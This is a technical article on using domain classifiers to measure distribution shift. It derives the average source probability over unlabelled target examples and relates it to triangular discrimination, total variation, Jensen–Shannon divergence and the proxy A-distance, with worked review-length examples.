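# Domain classifiers as a measure of distribution shift: the average source probability over unlabelled target examples

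## Source data, target data and the classifier that tells them apart

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Accuracy often falls when the two differ, but to measure the fall, someone has to label a sample of the new data with the right answers, which takes time and money. A cheaper way to detect shift is to train a domain classifier, a second model that predicts whether an input came from the old data or the new. The only labels it needs are the origins of the inputs, which are already known. If it can tell the two datasets apart, they differ in some detectable way. Its average estimated probability of "old" over the new examples is one measure of how far apart they are.

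A retailer might have a model that classifies book reviews as positive or negative and want to run it on unlabelled reviews of kitchen appliances. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) worked with Amazon reviews of this sort in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Their negative examples include a review recommending a book to fans of "pedestrian writing, lack-luster plots and hackneyed character development", and one from a customer who loves the way a deep fryer cooks but is returning a second one because the lid won't stay shut. A model fitted to book reviews has a useful weight for "love" and probably none for "lid", so it may well score the fryer review as positive. Ben-David and colleagues expected models to miss such cues when they move between products. They also thought that a single good sentiment classifier for all products probably exists, one that gives every positive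 word a high positive weight and every negative word a high negative weight.

Here the book reviews are the source data and the kitchen reviews are the target data. The source distribution P is the distribution of the data developers used to train the model or test it with labels. The target distribution Q is the distribution of the unlabelled inputs the model receives in use. The sentiment model is the task model, as distinct from the domain classifier. Its performance drop is its accuracy on source data minus its accuracy on target data, so a model that gets 90% of unseen book reviews right and 80% of kitchen reviews has a drop of ten percentage points. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, define the same quantity in terms of loss, as the loss on target data minus the loss on source data. Researchers still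 pose the problem in these terms. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) addresses how to estimate a trained image classifier's accuracy on an unlabelled test set, given a labelled source set.

### Three kinds of shift

Ben-David and colleagues define a domain as a distribution over inputs paired with a function that labels them. Either can change, and the usual name for the change depends on which one does.

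In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, reviewers may write about lids instead of plots, but any given text would still have the same label.

In label shift, the proportions of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. For example, a faulty batch of fryers might double the share of negative reviews without changing how negative reviews are written.

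In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes, so the same text gets a different label. A new labelling rule alone can cause this. Ben-David and colleagues discarded three-star reviews, while Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, counted them as negative. If a company treated three stars as positive when it built its model and as negative afterwards, the model would start making mistakes even if the reviews themselves did not change.

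Unlabelled inputs can reveal only a change in the distribution of inputs. Covariate shift is such a change by definition, so they can show it directly. Label shift usually changes the distribution of inputs too, because more negative reviews means more reviews with words like "returning" and "defective", but the inputs alone do not show which of the two kinds of shift occurred. Concept shift, in Elsahar and Gallé's strict sense, leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, so a domain classifier cannot detect it. For example, if one review in ten has three stars and the labelling rule for those reviews flips, a task model that had labelled them all correctly now gets them all wrong, and its accuracy drops by ten points.

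Chen and colleagues note that if the inputs follow the same distribution in both domains, any estimate based on inputs alone should show no change in performance, even though the target labels could be anything. They add that real shifts need not fit the categories. In their example, a model predicts which customers will leave a company, and two years later the departure rate has risen in some states and fallen in others, so inputs and labels have changed together. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that output a set of likely labels instead of one: when any kind of shift is possible, unlabelled inputs describe the shift in features, but only a labelled sample of target data can provide the remaining information about the shift.

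The name "domain classifier" is therefore a little misleading, because the classifier has access only to the first half of the pair, the distribution of inputs.

### The procedure

For the two sets of reviews it goes like this.

1. Draw equal numbers of source and target inputs, say 5,000 book reviews and 5,000 kitchen reviews, and ignore any sentiment labels.
2. Give each review a new label for its origin: 1 for source, 0 for target.
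3. Set part of the pool aside. On the rest, train a classifier that outputs probabilities, such as a logistic regression over word counts.
4. Run this classifier on the kitchen reviews in the part set aside. Each review x receives a source probability s(x), the estimated probability that it is a book review.
5. Take the mean of these values. With m held-out target reviews, the average source probability is (1/m) · Σ s(x).

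Samples of the size in step 1 are realistic. The collection that Ben-David and colleagues used has between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews and 1,600 labelled ones for each type of product. They turned each review into counts of single words and pairs of adjacent words, kept the 1,600 most frequent, and used linear classifiers throughout. The same features and type of classifier would also work for step 3, provided the classifier outputs a probability and not just a label.

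A classifier that cannot distinguish source from target examples gives every text a source probability close to the proportion of source examples in its training data. Equal samples make that value 0.5. If the classifier were trained on 9,000 book reviews from the source and 1,000 kitchen reviews from the target, the value would be about 0.9, and the average would look like near-perfect similarity when it only reflects the sampling.

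Held-out examples matter for a different reason. A flexible classifier can memorise which review came from which pile, and on its own training examples it will then output values close to 0 or 1 even if the two piles are random halves of one data set. (Cross-fitting, which rotates the held-out part so that every example gets a score from a classifier that did not train on it, avoids wasting data on this precaution.)

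The five steps don't use the task model. The average source probability for a move from book reviews to kitchen reviews is therefore the same for a robust sentiment model and a fragile one, although their performance may drop by very different amounts. The average source probability does depend on the choice of domain classifier and the features it uses. A classifier that used only punctuation marks would separate the two domains less well than one that used the words.

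### Reading the number

Suppose the held-out part contains only five kitchen reviews, and the classifier gives them source probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.88. The first three are about lids, blades and a dishwasher. The fourth is about an item that arrived on time and made a nice gift, which could be anything. The fifth is for a recipe stand but is mostly about the cookbook on it. The probabilities sum to 1.50, so the average source probability is 0.30.

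An average of 0.5 means that the domain classifier could not separate the two sets. Either the distributions are the same, or they differ in ways that this classifier did not detect with the features and data it had. The second possibility can never be ruled out, so 0.5 from a weak classifier is poor evidence of similarity. With an ideal classifier and samples of equal size, the average cannot exceed 0.5, so a value well above that suggests noise or a fault in the classifier rather than extra similarity.

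An average of 0.3 means that target inputs look, on the whole, partly but not mainly like source data, and very different situations can produce it. Every review might score 0.3, as when the two sets share a vocabulary but use it at somewhat different rates. Or 60% of the reviews might score 0.5 and the other 40% score 0, as when most of the target data is indistinguishable from source data and the rest is entirely new. A task model could perform quite differently in these two cases, so it is worth checking a histogram of the scores before relying on the mean.

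A value near 0 means that the classifier can identify almost every target input as target data. This is common with text, where a single word can be enough to reveal the source. As measured by the classifier, the two sets then overlap very little. Values this close to 0 also have almost no room to vary, so two target sets that score 0.01 and 0.02 may still differ a good deal in how hard they are for the task model.

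All of these interpretations require the scores to be calibrated probabilities. For example, among reviews with a score of 0.3, about three in ten should be book reviews.

### Where the idea comes from

This line of work began with a database problem, which was how to detect a change in the process behind a stream of data. In *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004) give the example of a factory where the strengths of metal beams no longer follow the old pattern. They compared a fixed reference window of past data with a sliding window of recent data, using a measure called the A-distance. It takes the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event in a chosen family, such as intervals or rectangles, and they computed it without training a classifier. They preferred it to total variation distance, which takes the largest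 difference over all events, because total variation registers differences that nobody cares about (their example is a pair of distributions that differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal is 5) and because detecting it can take arbitrarily large samples.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues introduced the classifier in 2006 in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, where they pointed out that finding the event on which two samples differ most is the same task as finding the classifier that best separates them. They tested this on a part-of-speech tagger adapted from the Wall Street Journal to biomedical abstracts. A linear classifier trained on a million words, half from each side, gave a distance of 1.796 out of a maximum of 2, which corresponds to an error rate of about one in twenty. A year later, in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira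 (2007) applied the approach to product reviews and reported a measure of domain similarity that correlates well with how far a classifier can adapt from one product to another. They suggested using it to decide which few domains are worth labelling. The 2010 paper by Ben-David and colleagues described the method in its familiar form, in which source inputs are labelled 0 and target inputs 1, a classifier is trained on them, and the distance is computed from its error.

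The average source probability differs from this tradition in that last step. Error counts wrong classifications and ignores how far each score is from the threshold. In the five-review example, a threshold of 0.5 classifies four reviews correctly and one incorrectly, so the error on the target side is 0.2. If the gift review had scored 0.01 instead of 0.45, the error would be the same, but the average source probability would fall from 0.30 to about 0.21. The papers of 2006 and 2010 are therefore precursors of the average source probability but do not use it.

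Other researchers have kept the classifier's probabilities, but for other purposes. According to the survey *Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020), Chen and Huang (2016) worked in the opposite direction in machine translation, scoring source text by its probability of being target text to select training sentences that resemble the target. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) scores target examples and weights each one by its probability of being target when estimating a bound on the task model's error. It does not average the weights into a distance.

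Statisticians approached the problem through two-sample tests, which check whether two samples come from the same distribution. According to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), the original classifier-based test trained a classifier on the pooled data, scored every point and compared the two sets of scores; later versions use accuracy. Cai, Goggin and Jiang returned to probabilities in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019), using the classifier's odds to approximate the likelihood ratio of the two samples. *From Imbalance to Evidence* (2026) still bases its test on error, averaging it by class so that unequal sample sizes do not favour either sample.

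Two measures come closer to the average source probability over target examples. Elsahar and Gallé give a formula that averages the gap between the domain classifier's output, a number between 0 and 1, and the label for each example's true origin. Read literally, this is an average of probabilities, but it includes both source and target examples, and they describe it as classification accuracy. With equal numbers of source and target examples, an ideal classifier would have the same average gap on both groups, so including the source examples matters only for real classifiers. The other measure comes from medicine. *Measuring Clinical Trial Generalizability* credits Stuart and colleagues (2011) with comparing a trial's patients with the population the trial is meant to inform. Their propensity scores, each patient's estimated probability of being in the trial, are source probabilities, with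 the trial as the source. Stuart and colleagues proposed measuring the difference between the mean score in the trial and the mean score in the population, in standard deviations.

None of these works uses the mean source probability over target examples alone as a distance. Most of the published evidence on whether separable source and target data go with lost accuracy therefore concerns the domain classifier's error, and it applies to the average source probability only to the extent that the two are correlated.

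## What the average source probability measures

An ideal domain classifier, which trained classifiers only approximate, gives every input the true probability that it came from the source data. Its average source probability over the target examples is an exact measure of how much the two distributions overlap, and a simple rescaling turns this average into a measure of difference that statisticians have used since the 1950s.

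Suppose the classifier's only input is whether a review is long, medium or short. Of the book reviews, 50% are long, 30% are medium and 20% are short. Of the kitchen reviews, 20% are long, 30% are medium and 50% are short. A pool of 1,000 book reviews and 1,000 kitchen reviews then contains 700 long reviews, and 500 of those are about books, so a long review has a source probability of 5/7.

| Length | Share of source, p | Share of target, q | Source probability, s | q × s |
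|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5/7 | 0.143 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1/2 | 0.150 |
| Short | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2/7 | 0.143 |

Each entry in the last column is the source probability for a given length multiplied by the share of kitchen reviews with that length. The entries add up to 61/140, or about 0.436, which is the average source probability.

### From Bayes' rule to triangular discrimination

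The general case works the same way. Let p(x) and q(x) be the source and target densities at x, or the shares when inputs fall into separate kinds. With equal samples, Bayes' rule gives

s(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Averaging over the target distribution means multiplying by q(x) and integrating. Call the result A:

A = ∫ pq/(p + q) dx.

When inputs are discrete, the integral is a sum. An input contributes to A only if both distributions can produce it, because the product pq is zero otherwise.

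To get from overlap to difference, start with the identity (p − q)² = (p + q)² − 4pq. Divide both sides by p + q, integrate, and halve. Each density integrates to 1, so ∫(p + q) dx = 2, and the result is

½ ∫ (p − q)²/(p + q) dx = 1 − 2A.

In the example, long and short reviews each have a squared difference of 0.09 and a sum of 0.7, and medium reviews add nothing. The left side is therefore ½ × (0.09/0.7 + 0.09/0.7) = 9/70, about 0.129, and the right side is 1 − 2 × 61/140, which is also 9/70. The left side is never negative, so A is at most 0.5.

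The expression on the left is the triangular discrimination, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Österreicher (2013), in *Distances Based on the Perimeter of the Risk Set*, traces it to Sanghvi (1953), who was comparing genetic and morphological methods for studying biological differences. Vajda, in *On Metric Divergences of Probability Measures* (2009), calls it the squared Le Cam distance and credits Vincze (1981) and Le Cam (1986) with introducing it independently. Results about it appear under several names and on different scales. *On f-Divergences* (2018), for example, omits the factor of ½, so its values run from 0 to 2.

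The link to classification is more recent. *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a Nonparametric Divergence Measure* (Berisha, Wisler and colleagues, 2014) derives the identity above for two classes of any relative size, as a step towards bounding the error of the best possible classifier. *A Dimension-Independent discriminant between distributions* (2018) calls the measure the Henze–Penrose divergence and applies it to the same problem.

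If a fraction π of the pool is source data, the ideal average over target examples is π(1 − D), where D is Berisha and colleagues' divergence for that fraction. Dividing the average by π gives 1 for identical distributions, but it doesn't make results from samples with different proportions comparable, because D is a different measure for each value of π. With 9,000 book reviews and 1,000 kitchen reviews, the average in the length example is about 0.853. Dividing by 0.9 gives 0.948, so D is 0.052, less than half of the 0.129 that equal samples give for the same two distributions.

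### Two bell curves moving apart

Three kinds of input are easy to check by hand, but most features vary continuously. Take a single feature that follows a normal distribution with variance 1 in both domains, with mean 0 in the source and mean d in the target. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is then exp(dx − d²/2), so the ideal source probability is

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(dx − d²/2)).

This is a logistic curve, so logistic regression on x has exactly the right form. The average has no simple formula, but numerical integration gives the values below. The last column is for Cauchy distributions of unit scale, which are also bell-shaped but have much heavier tails.

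| Gap between centres, d | A, normal | 1 − 2A, normal | Total variation, normal | A, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.398 | 0.204 | 0.383 | 0.447 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.550 | 0.683 | 0.354 |
| 3 | 0.099 | 0.803 | 0.866 | 0.277 |
| 4 | 0.034 | 0.931 | 0.954 | 0.224 |

As the gap between source and target grows, the average source probability A falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and slowly again as it nears zero. A gap of a fifth of a standard deviation lowers it only from 0.5 to 0.495. The triangular discrimination depends on squared differences, so halving a small gap divides 1 − 2A by about four. Mild shifts therefore leave A very close to 0.5 and are hard to tell from no shift.

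The values in the Cauchy column can be calculated from a formula. *On f-divergences between Cauchy distributions* (2021) gives the triangular divergence in closed form, which for two distributions of unit scale leads to A = 1/√(d² + 4). At a gap of 4 the average is 0.224, nearly seven times the value for normal distributions. Two Cauchy densities are almost equal far out in the tails, so an extreme input is almost equally likely to have come from either distribution and scores close to 0.5. With normal distributions, a more extreme input belongs more clearly to one side. The same gap between centres can therefore produce very different averages, depending on the shape of the data.

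The average source probability, A, can also reveal a shift between distributions with the same mean. *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data* (Wilson, 1972) includes a pair of normal distributions with the same mean and variances of 1 and 4. For that pair, A is about 0.42, although comparing the means would show no difference.

### Whether it is a distance

In mathematics, a distance, or metric, must be zero only when the two things compared are the same, must not depend on their order, and must never be greater than the total distance by way of a third thing. The average source probability, A, is largest when the distributions agree, whereas a distance should be smallest then, so the candidate for a distance is 1 − 2A.

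The integrand (p − q)²/(p + q) is never negative, so the integral is zero only if p and q agree everywhere, apart from a set of inputs with probability zero. At the other extreme, 1 − 2A equals 1 only if the distributions have no inputs in common.

A is also symmetric between source and target, even though the procedure averages only over target examples. The ideal classifier's probability of "target" is 1 − s(x) = q/(p + q). Its average over source examples is ∫ pq/(p + q) dx, which equals A. In the length example, the mean source probability is 0.564 over book reviews and 0.436 over kitchen reviews, which add up to 1. The ideal classifier's scores on source examples therefore add no information about the size of the shift.

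The gap between the two means is therefore exactly 1 − 2A. If the propensity scores are ideal and the two groups are separate and equal in size, Stuart and colleagues' measure for clinical trials is thus the triangular discrimination divided by a standard deviation.

1 − 2A violates the triangle inequality. For example, a third website whose reviews are half book reviews and half kitchen reviews would have 35% long, 30% medium and 35% short reviews. 1 − 2A is about 0.034 between this mixture and either the book reviews or the kitchen reviews. These two values add up to 0.067, which is less than the 0.129 between the book reviews and the kitchen reviews. The square root of 1 − 2A does satisfy the inequality. In this example, the two square roots are about 0.184 each and add up to 0.367, which is more than the 0.359 between the book reviews and the kitchen reviews.

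That the square root works for every set of distributions needs a proof. *Hilbert Exclusion* (2016), a work on searching large collections by similarity, has a short one, which uses the identity (u − v)² = (u + v)² − 4uv to show that the measure is a squared distance in disguise. One way to make this explicit is to replace each density value u by a decaying curve,

h_u(t) = √2 · u · exp(−ut), for t from 0 to infinity.

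The product of two such curves, h_u and h_v, integrates to 2uv/(u + v), and the square of h_u integrates to u. The squared difference between the curves therefore integrates to

u + v − 4uv/(u + v) = (u − v)²/(u + v),

which is the integrand of the triangular discrimination with u = p(x) and v = q(x). Integrating over x as well gives the squared straight-line distance between two points in a space of infinitely many dimensions. Straight-line distances obey the triangle inequality, so √(1 − 2A) does too, since it differs from such a distance only by a constant factor.

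Measures of this type normally need a square root to become metrics. Vajda proves that among f-divergences, which average a convex function of the ratio p/q, only total variation distance and its multiples satisfy the triangle inequality without being transformed. The proof uses a pair of mirror-image distributions and their midpoint, as the third website does. Some f-divergences do not become metrics when raised to any power, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is probably the best known. According to *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), this is because no power makes it symmetric.

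This failure matters when monitoring gradual drift. Suppose a normally distributed feature with variance 1 moves by a fifth of a standard deviation each week. Comparing each week with the one before gives an average source probability of 0.495, so 1 − 2A is about 0.01. Over ten weeks these values sum to about 0.10, but the feature has moved by two standard deviations, and comparing the last week with the starting point gives an average of 0.225, so 1 − 2A is 0.55. The fixed reference window that Kifer and colleagues used in 2004 avoids this problem.

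Discarding detail can never increase an f-divergence, which Vajda lists as a basic property. If the classifier can only distinguish short reviews from the rest, the shares become 0.8 and 0.2 in the source and 0.5 and 0.5 in the target. The triangular discrimination drops from 0.129 to 0.099, and the average rises from 0.436 to 0.451. Merging kinds of input leaves these values unchanged only when the merged kinds have the same ratio p/q, and therefore the same source probability. So for an ideal classifier, the difference measured from a subset of the features is a lower limit on the difference between the full distributions.

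### Bounds from total variation

Total variation distance is easier to interpret than the triangular discrimination, since it is the largest difference in probability for any single event. In the length example it is 0.3, because 50% of book reviews and 20% of kitchen reviews are long, and no other event differs by more. The average source probability does not determine the total variation distance (TV), but it does confine it:

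TV² ≤ 1 − 2A ≤ TV.

The proof uses r(x) = |2s(x) − 1|, which measures how decisive each score is. It is 0 for an input that could equally well have come from either side and 1 for an input that could only have come from one. Substituting s = p/(p + q) gives r = |p − q|/(p + q). Over the pooled data, whose density is (p + q)/2, the mean of r is ½∫|p − q| dx, which is the total variation distance. The mean of r² is ½∫(p − q)²/(p + q) dx, which is 1 − 2A. Since r lies between 0 and 1, r² is never larger than r, which gives the upper bound on 1 − 2A. The lower bound holds because the square of a mean is never larger than the mean of the squares.

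In the example, r is 3/7 for long and short reviews, which together make up 70% of the pool, and 0 for medium ones. The mean of r is 0.3 and the mean of r² is 0.129, which lies between 0.09 and 0.3 as required.

Vajda derives the same bounds and remarks that the result seems to be new. It was at least implicit in a general theorem from 1989 by Feldman and Österreicher, which gives the bounds with the right choice of convex function. Österreicher quotes this theorem.

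Neither bound can be tightened. The lower bound is exact when r is the same for every input. For instance, if reviews come in only two lengths, with shares of 65% and 35% in the source and the reverse in the target, then r is 0.3 for both lengths and 1 − 2A is 0.09. *On Relations Between Tight Bounds for Symmetric f-Divergences and Binary Divergences* (2022) identifies the two-valued case as the one that attains the lower bound. The upper bound is exact when every input either gives no information about which dataset it came from or identifies that dataset with certainty. If 70% of each dataset comes from a common pool and the remaining 30% is unique to that dataset, then r is 0 for examples from the pool and 1 for the rest, and 1 − 2A is 0.3.

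The total variation distance is 0.3 in both of these cases and in the original example, but the average source probability is 0.455, 0.350 and 0.436 respectively. The triangular discrimination gives more weight to a small group of unmistakable inputs than to a slight tilt across all of them. A measure that depends only on the ideal classifier's error, such as the proxy A-distance, cannot separate the three, because the error is 0.35 each time. (Other summaries of the scores weight them differently again. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, shows that with equal priors the information an input gives about its origin is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.)

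The bounds also convert an observed average into a range for the total variation distance. If the ideal average is 0.45, then 1 − 2A is 0.10 and the distance is between 0.10 and 0.32. If it is 0.30, the distance is between 0.40 and 0.63. The range is narrow when the source and target distributions barely overlap, and wide for the moderate shifts that are common in practice.

### The error of a nearest-neighbour classifier

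The average source probability A is also the error rate that a one-nearest-neighbour domain classifier approaches as its training data grows, given equal numbers of source and target examples. This classifier gives each new input the label of the most similar training example, so this way of understanding A does not involve predicted probabilities.

The reason is that in a very large sample the nearest neighbour of x is so close to x that it has practically the same source probability. The origin of x and the origin of its neighbour then behave like two independent draws, each "source" with probability s. The classifier is wrong when they differ, which happens with probability 2s(1 − s). Averaging this over the pooled density gives

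∫ (p + q)/2 · 2pq/(p + q)² dx = ∫ pq/(p + q) dx = A.

The value of 2s(1 − s) is 20/49 for long and short reviews and 1/2 for medium ones. The average of these values, weighted by each group's share of the pool, is again 0.436. So an average source probability of 0.436 means that if we pick a review from the pool and then another practically identical to it, the two come from different domains about 44% of the time.

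Cover and Hart proved the limit in 1967 under conditions on the densities. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gives two proofs that it holds for every distribution. Exact duplicates in the data can still keep an individual classifier's error from converging to A. In the length example, all long reviews are the same input to the classifier. If it breaks ties by taking the earliest training example, it gives every long review the label of the first one in its training data, however much data is added. It would be wrong on 2/7 of long reviews if that first one came from the source and on 5/7 if it came from the target, so its error would equal A only on average over training samples. Devroye shows that when no single input has positive probability, the error of an individual classifier also converges to A.

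Cover and Hart also showed that this limit lies between e and 2e(1 − e), where e is the error of the ideal classifier. When the source and target samples are the same size, e = (1 − TV)/2, and their inequality becomes TV² ≤ 1 − 2A ≤ TV. Their result on nearest neighbours is then equivalent to the bounds on the triangular discrimination.

In principle, one could estimate A without training a model that outputs probabilities. Wilson's calculations suggest that about 50 labelled examples are enough to bring the one-nearest-neighbour error close to its limit for single features like those above. Berisha and colleagues use a related method for data with more features. They connect all the points in the pooled sample by the shortest possible network of lines and count the lines that join points of different classes. They prove that this count divided by the number of points tends to A when the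 two samples are the same size.

One test of the method used two normal distributions in eight dimensions that differ in only one, where the means are 2.56 standard deviations apart. The other seven features carry no information, so the true value of A is the same as for that one feature alone, about 0.146. The estimates averaged 0.182 with 100 points, 0.169 with 500 and 0.165 with 1,000. They get closer to the true value as the sample grows, but even the last is nearly 0.02 too high, because in eight dimensions even the closest points are some way apart. A logistic regression has the right form for this problem and can learn weights near zero for the seven useless features, which is a good reason to train a domain classifier instead of counting neighbours.

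## Other numbers taken from the same classifier

Researchers who train a domain classifier usually report its error, its log loss or the area under its ROC curve. All three are computed from the same scores s(x) as the average source probability A, and for an ideal classifier each measures how much the two distributions overlap. The table gives their values for the book and kitchen reviews that differ only in length.

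| Number | Ideal value | No shift | Length example | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average source probability, A | (1 − triangular discrimination)/2 | 0.5 | 0.436 | 0 |
| Balanced error, e | (1 − TV)/2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 |
| PAD, 2(1 − 2e) | 2 × TV | 0 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Log loss | ln 2 − Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.693 | 0.627 | 0 |
| Area under the ROC curve | see below | 0.5 | 0.695 | 1 |

The balanced error e is the average of the error rates on source and target examples. The best rule assigns long reviews to the source, short ones to the target, and medium ones to either. If medium reviews go to the source, the rule is wrong on 20% of book reviews and 50% of kitchen reviews, so e is 0.35. The proxy A-distance (PAD) is then 0.6, twice the total variation distance of 0.3.

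The log loss is the average of −ln(the probability the classifier gave to the true origin). Logistic regression and most neural classifiers train by minimising it, so it costs nothing extra to compute. Its best possible value is known from work on image generation. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained one network to produce artificial data and a second, the discriminator, to tell them from real data. The discriminator is a domain classifier under another name. They proved that its best average log-likelihood depends on the two distributions only through their Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS). *KGAN* (2017) puts the same result in terms of the loss:

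log loss = ln 2 − JS.

To get JS, take the equal mixture m = (p + q)/2, compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence from each distribution to m, and average the two. For the book reviews this divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.35) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.35), which is about 0.066. Medium reviews add nothing. The kitchen reviews give the same value, so JS is 0.066 nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. (Replacing the logarithm with the squared gap between score and true origin gives the Brier score. For an ideal classifier it is exactly A/2, so it adds nothing to the average source probability.)

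The ROC curve plots, for every threshold, the share of source examples that score above it against the share of target examples that do. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random source example scores higher than a random target example, counting a tie as half. A long book review scores higher than 80% of kitchen reviews and ties with the other 20%, and half of book reviews are long, so long reviews contribute 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.45. Medium reviews contribute 0.195 and short ones 0.05, so the AUC is 0.695. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes the accuracy or AUC of such a classifier as a widely used signal for monitoring deployed models.

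If the ideal classifier is given one source and one target example in random order and tells which is which by picking the one with the higher score, it is right with probability AUC. Therefore 2·AUC − 1 is the total variation distance between the distributions of the pair in its two possible orders. This is at least the ordinary total variation distance (TV) between source and target, because the first example alone gives that much information, and at most 2·TV − TV². In the length example it is 0.39, between the bounds of 0.30 and 0.51.

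AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so errors that preserve the order do not change it. If a badly fitted classifier squared every source probability, the AUC would still be 0.695, but the average source probability would fall from 0.436 to 0.218.

### Why they can disagree about which shift is larger

These numbers can rank shifts differently, so the choice between them matters. The next table compares the length example with three other shifts. One is the earlier case of two lengths with reversed shares. In the other two, most reviews come from a common pool and the rest are unmistakably from one side.

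| Shift | 1 − 2A | PAD (0 to 2) | JS, nats | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds, 65/35 reversed | 0.090 | 0.60 | 0.046 | 0.650 |
| Length example | 0.129 | 0.60 | 0.066 | 0.695 |
| 8% of each side unmistakable | 0.080 | 0.16 | 0.055 | 0.577 |
| 20% of each side unmistakable | 0.200 | 0.40 | 0.139 | 0.680 |

The length example is a larger shift than the example with 20% unmistakable reviews when measured by PAD or AUC, but a smaller one when measured by the average source probability or JS.

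The disagreement comes from how much each number depends on the decisiveness of a score, r = |2s − 1|. Over the pooled data, total variation is the mean of r and 1 − 2A is the mean of r². JS is the mean of

r²/2 + r⁴/12 + r⁶/30 + …

Like 1 − 2A, JS therefore gives much less weight than PAD does to a mild tilt across many reviews. AUC has no such formula because it compares examples in pairs.

The series also shows how closely JS is related to the average source probability. The first term is half of r², and since no higher power of r exceeds r², the sum is at most r² ln 2. JS therefore lies between 0.5 and 0.693 times 1 − 2A. The two measures can rank a pair of shifts differently only if the shifts' values of 1 − 2A differ by less than about 39%, as those in the first and third rows do. Published results on log loss should therefore apply fairly well to the average source probability, at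 least for classifiers near the ideal. Results on error apply less reliably.

All of these measures tend to zero together as a shift vanishes. *Addressing GAN Training Instabilities via Tunable Classification Losses* (2023) uses the inequality JS ≤ TV × ln 2 as half of a proof that JS tends to zero exactly when total variation does. Between the extremes, though, no single way of ranking shifts is right. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), Ribero, Schrab and Gretton built tests from a range of f-divergences, the family that includes total variation, JS and the triangular discrimination. Different divergences detected different localised differences, and no test consistently beat the others, so they built a combined test that uses several divergences.

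### H-divergence and the proxy A-distance

So far the classifier has been ideal. A real one belongs to some limited class, such as linear classifiers on word counts, and Ben-David and colleagues make that class part of the definition of distance. Let H be a class of classifiers that output 0 or 1, and call the share of inputs to which a classifier h gives a 1 its acceptance rate. The H-divergence is twice the largest difference between the acceptance rates on source and target for any classifier in the class:

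d_H(P, Q) = 2 · max over h in H of |P(h(x) = 1) − Q(h(x) = 1)|.

Strictly, the H-divergence uses a least upper bound rather than a maximum, because a maximum may not exist. If H contains every possible rule about length, the H-divergence in the example is 0.6. If its only rules are "medium" and "not medium", the H-divergence is 0, because 30% of reviews are medium in both domains. The H-divergence cannot exceed twice the total variation distance, because the total variation distance takes the maximum over all events.

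As in Kifer and colleagues' A-distance, the restriction makes it possible to estimate the distance from finite samples and leaves out irrelevant differences, which here are those that no classifier in the class could act on.

Estimating the H-divergence is possible for classes of limited complexity, but the guarantee can be very loose. Their lemma says that with m examples from each side, the true value exceeds the value in the sample by at most

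4 · √((d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. A linear classifier on 1,600 word features has a VC dimension of 1,601. With 5,000 reviews from each side and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 6.9, although the H-divergence itself cannot exceed 2. Getting the margin down to 0.1 would take nearly 50 million reviews from each side. This is a worst case over all distributions and all classifiers in H, and held-out data give a far better idea of how one particular classifier performs.

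If H contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, the H-divergence equals 2(1 − 2e), where e is the lowest balanced error that any classifier in H achieves. Finding that classifier is usually intractable. PAD is a proxy because it replaces e with the error of the classifier that an ordinary training algorithm finds.

In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) pool the source and target examples and split the pool at random into two halves. They train linear support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, on the first half. They try a large range of values for C, the constant that sets how heavily training errors count. They then measure each classifier's error on the second half and compute 2(1 − 2e), where e is the lowest of these errors.

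Taking the lowest error biases the PAD upwards, because the same examples are used to choose the classifier and to measure its error. With 2,000 held-out examples and no shift at all, the best of ten independent classifiers would have an error of about 0.483 by chance, which gives a PAD of 0.07. The real bias is smaller, because classifiers that differ only in C are far from independent. Using a third portion of data for the final measurement would remove the bias.

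PAD values can be compared only if they come from comparable features. Ganin and colleagues note that larger hidden layers tend to make the domains easier to separate, and they fixed the size at 100 units when comparing networks. On Amazon reviews, they also reproduced the odd-looking result that adding features from a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore corrupted inputs, raised PAD above its value for the raw word counts. The network computed these features from the same counts, so they cannot contain more information about where a review came from. They must have made the existing information easier for a linear classifier to use.

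The scale of the PAD also varies. Ganin and colleagues use 2(1 − 2e), which runs from 0 to 2, and Elsahar and Gallé use 1 − 2e, which runs from 0 to 1. A PAD of 0.6 therefore indicates a moderate shift on the first scale and a substantial one on the second.

More importantly, Elsahar and Gallé's formula averages the classifier's outputs instead of counting its errors:

PAD = 1 − 2E, with E = 1 − mean of |G(x) − I(x)|,

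where G(x) is the domain classifier's output and I(x) is 1 for source examples and 0 for target examples.

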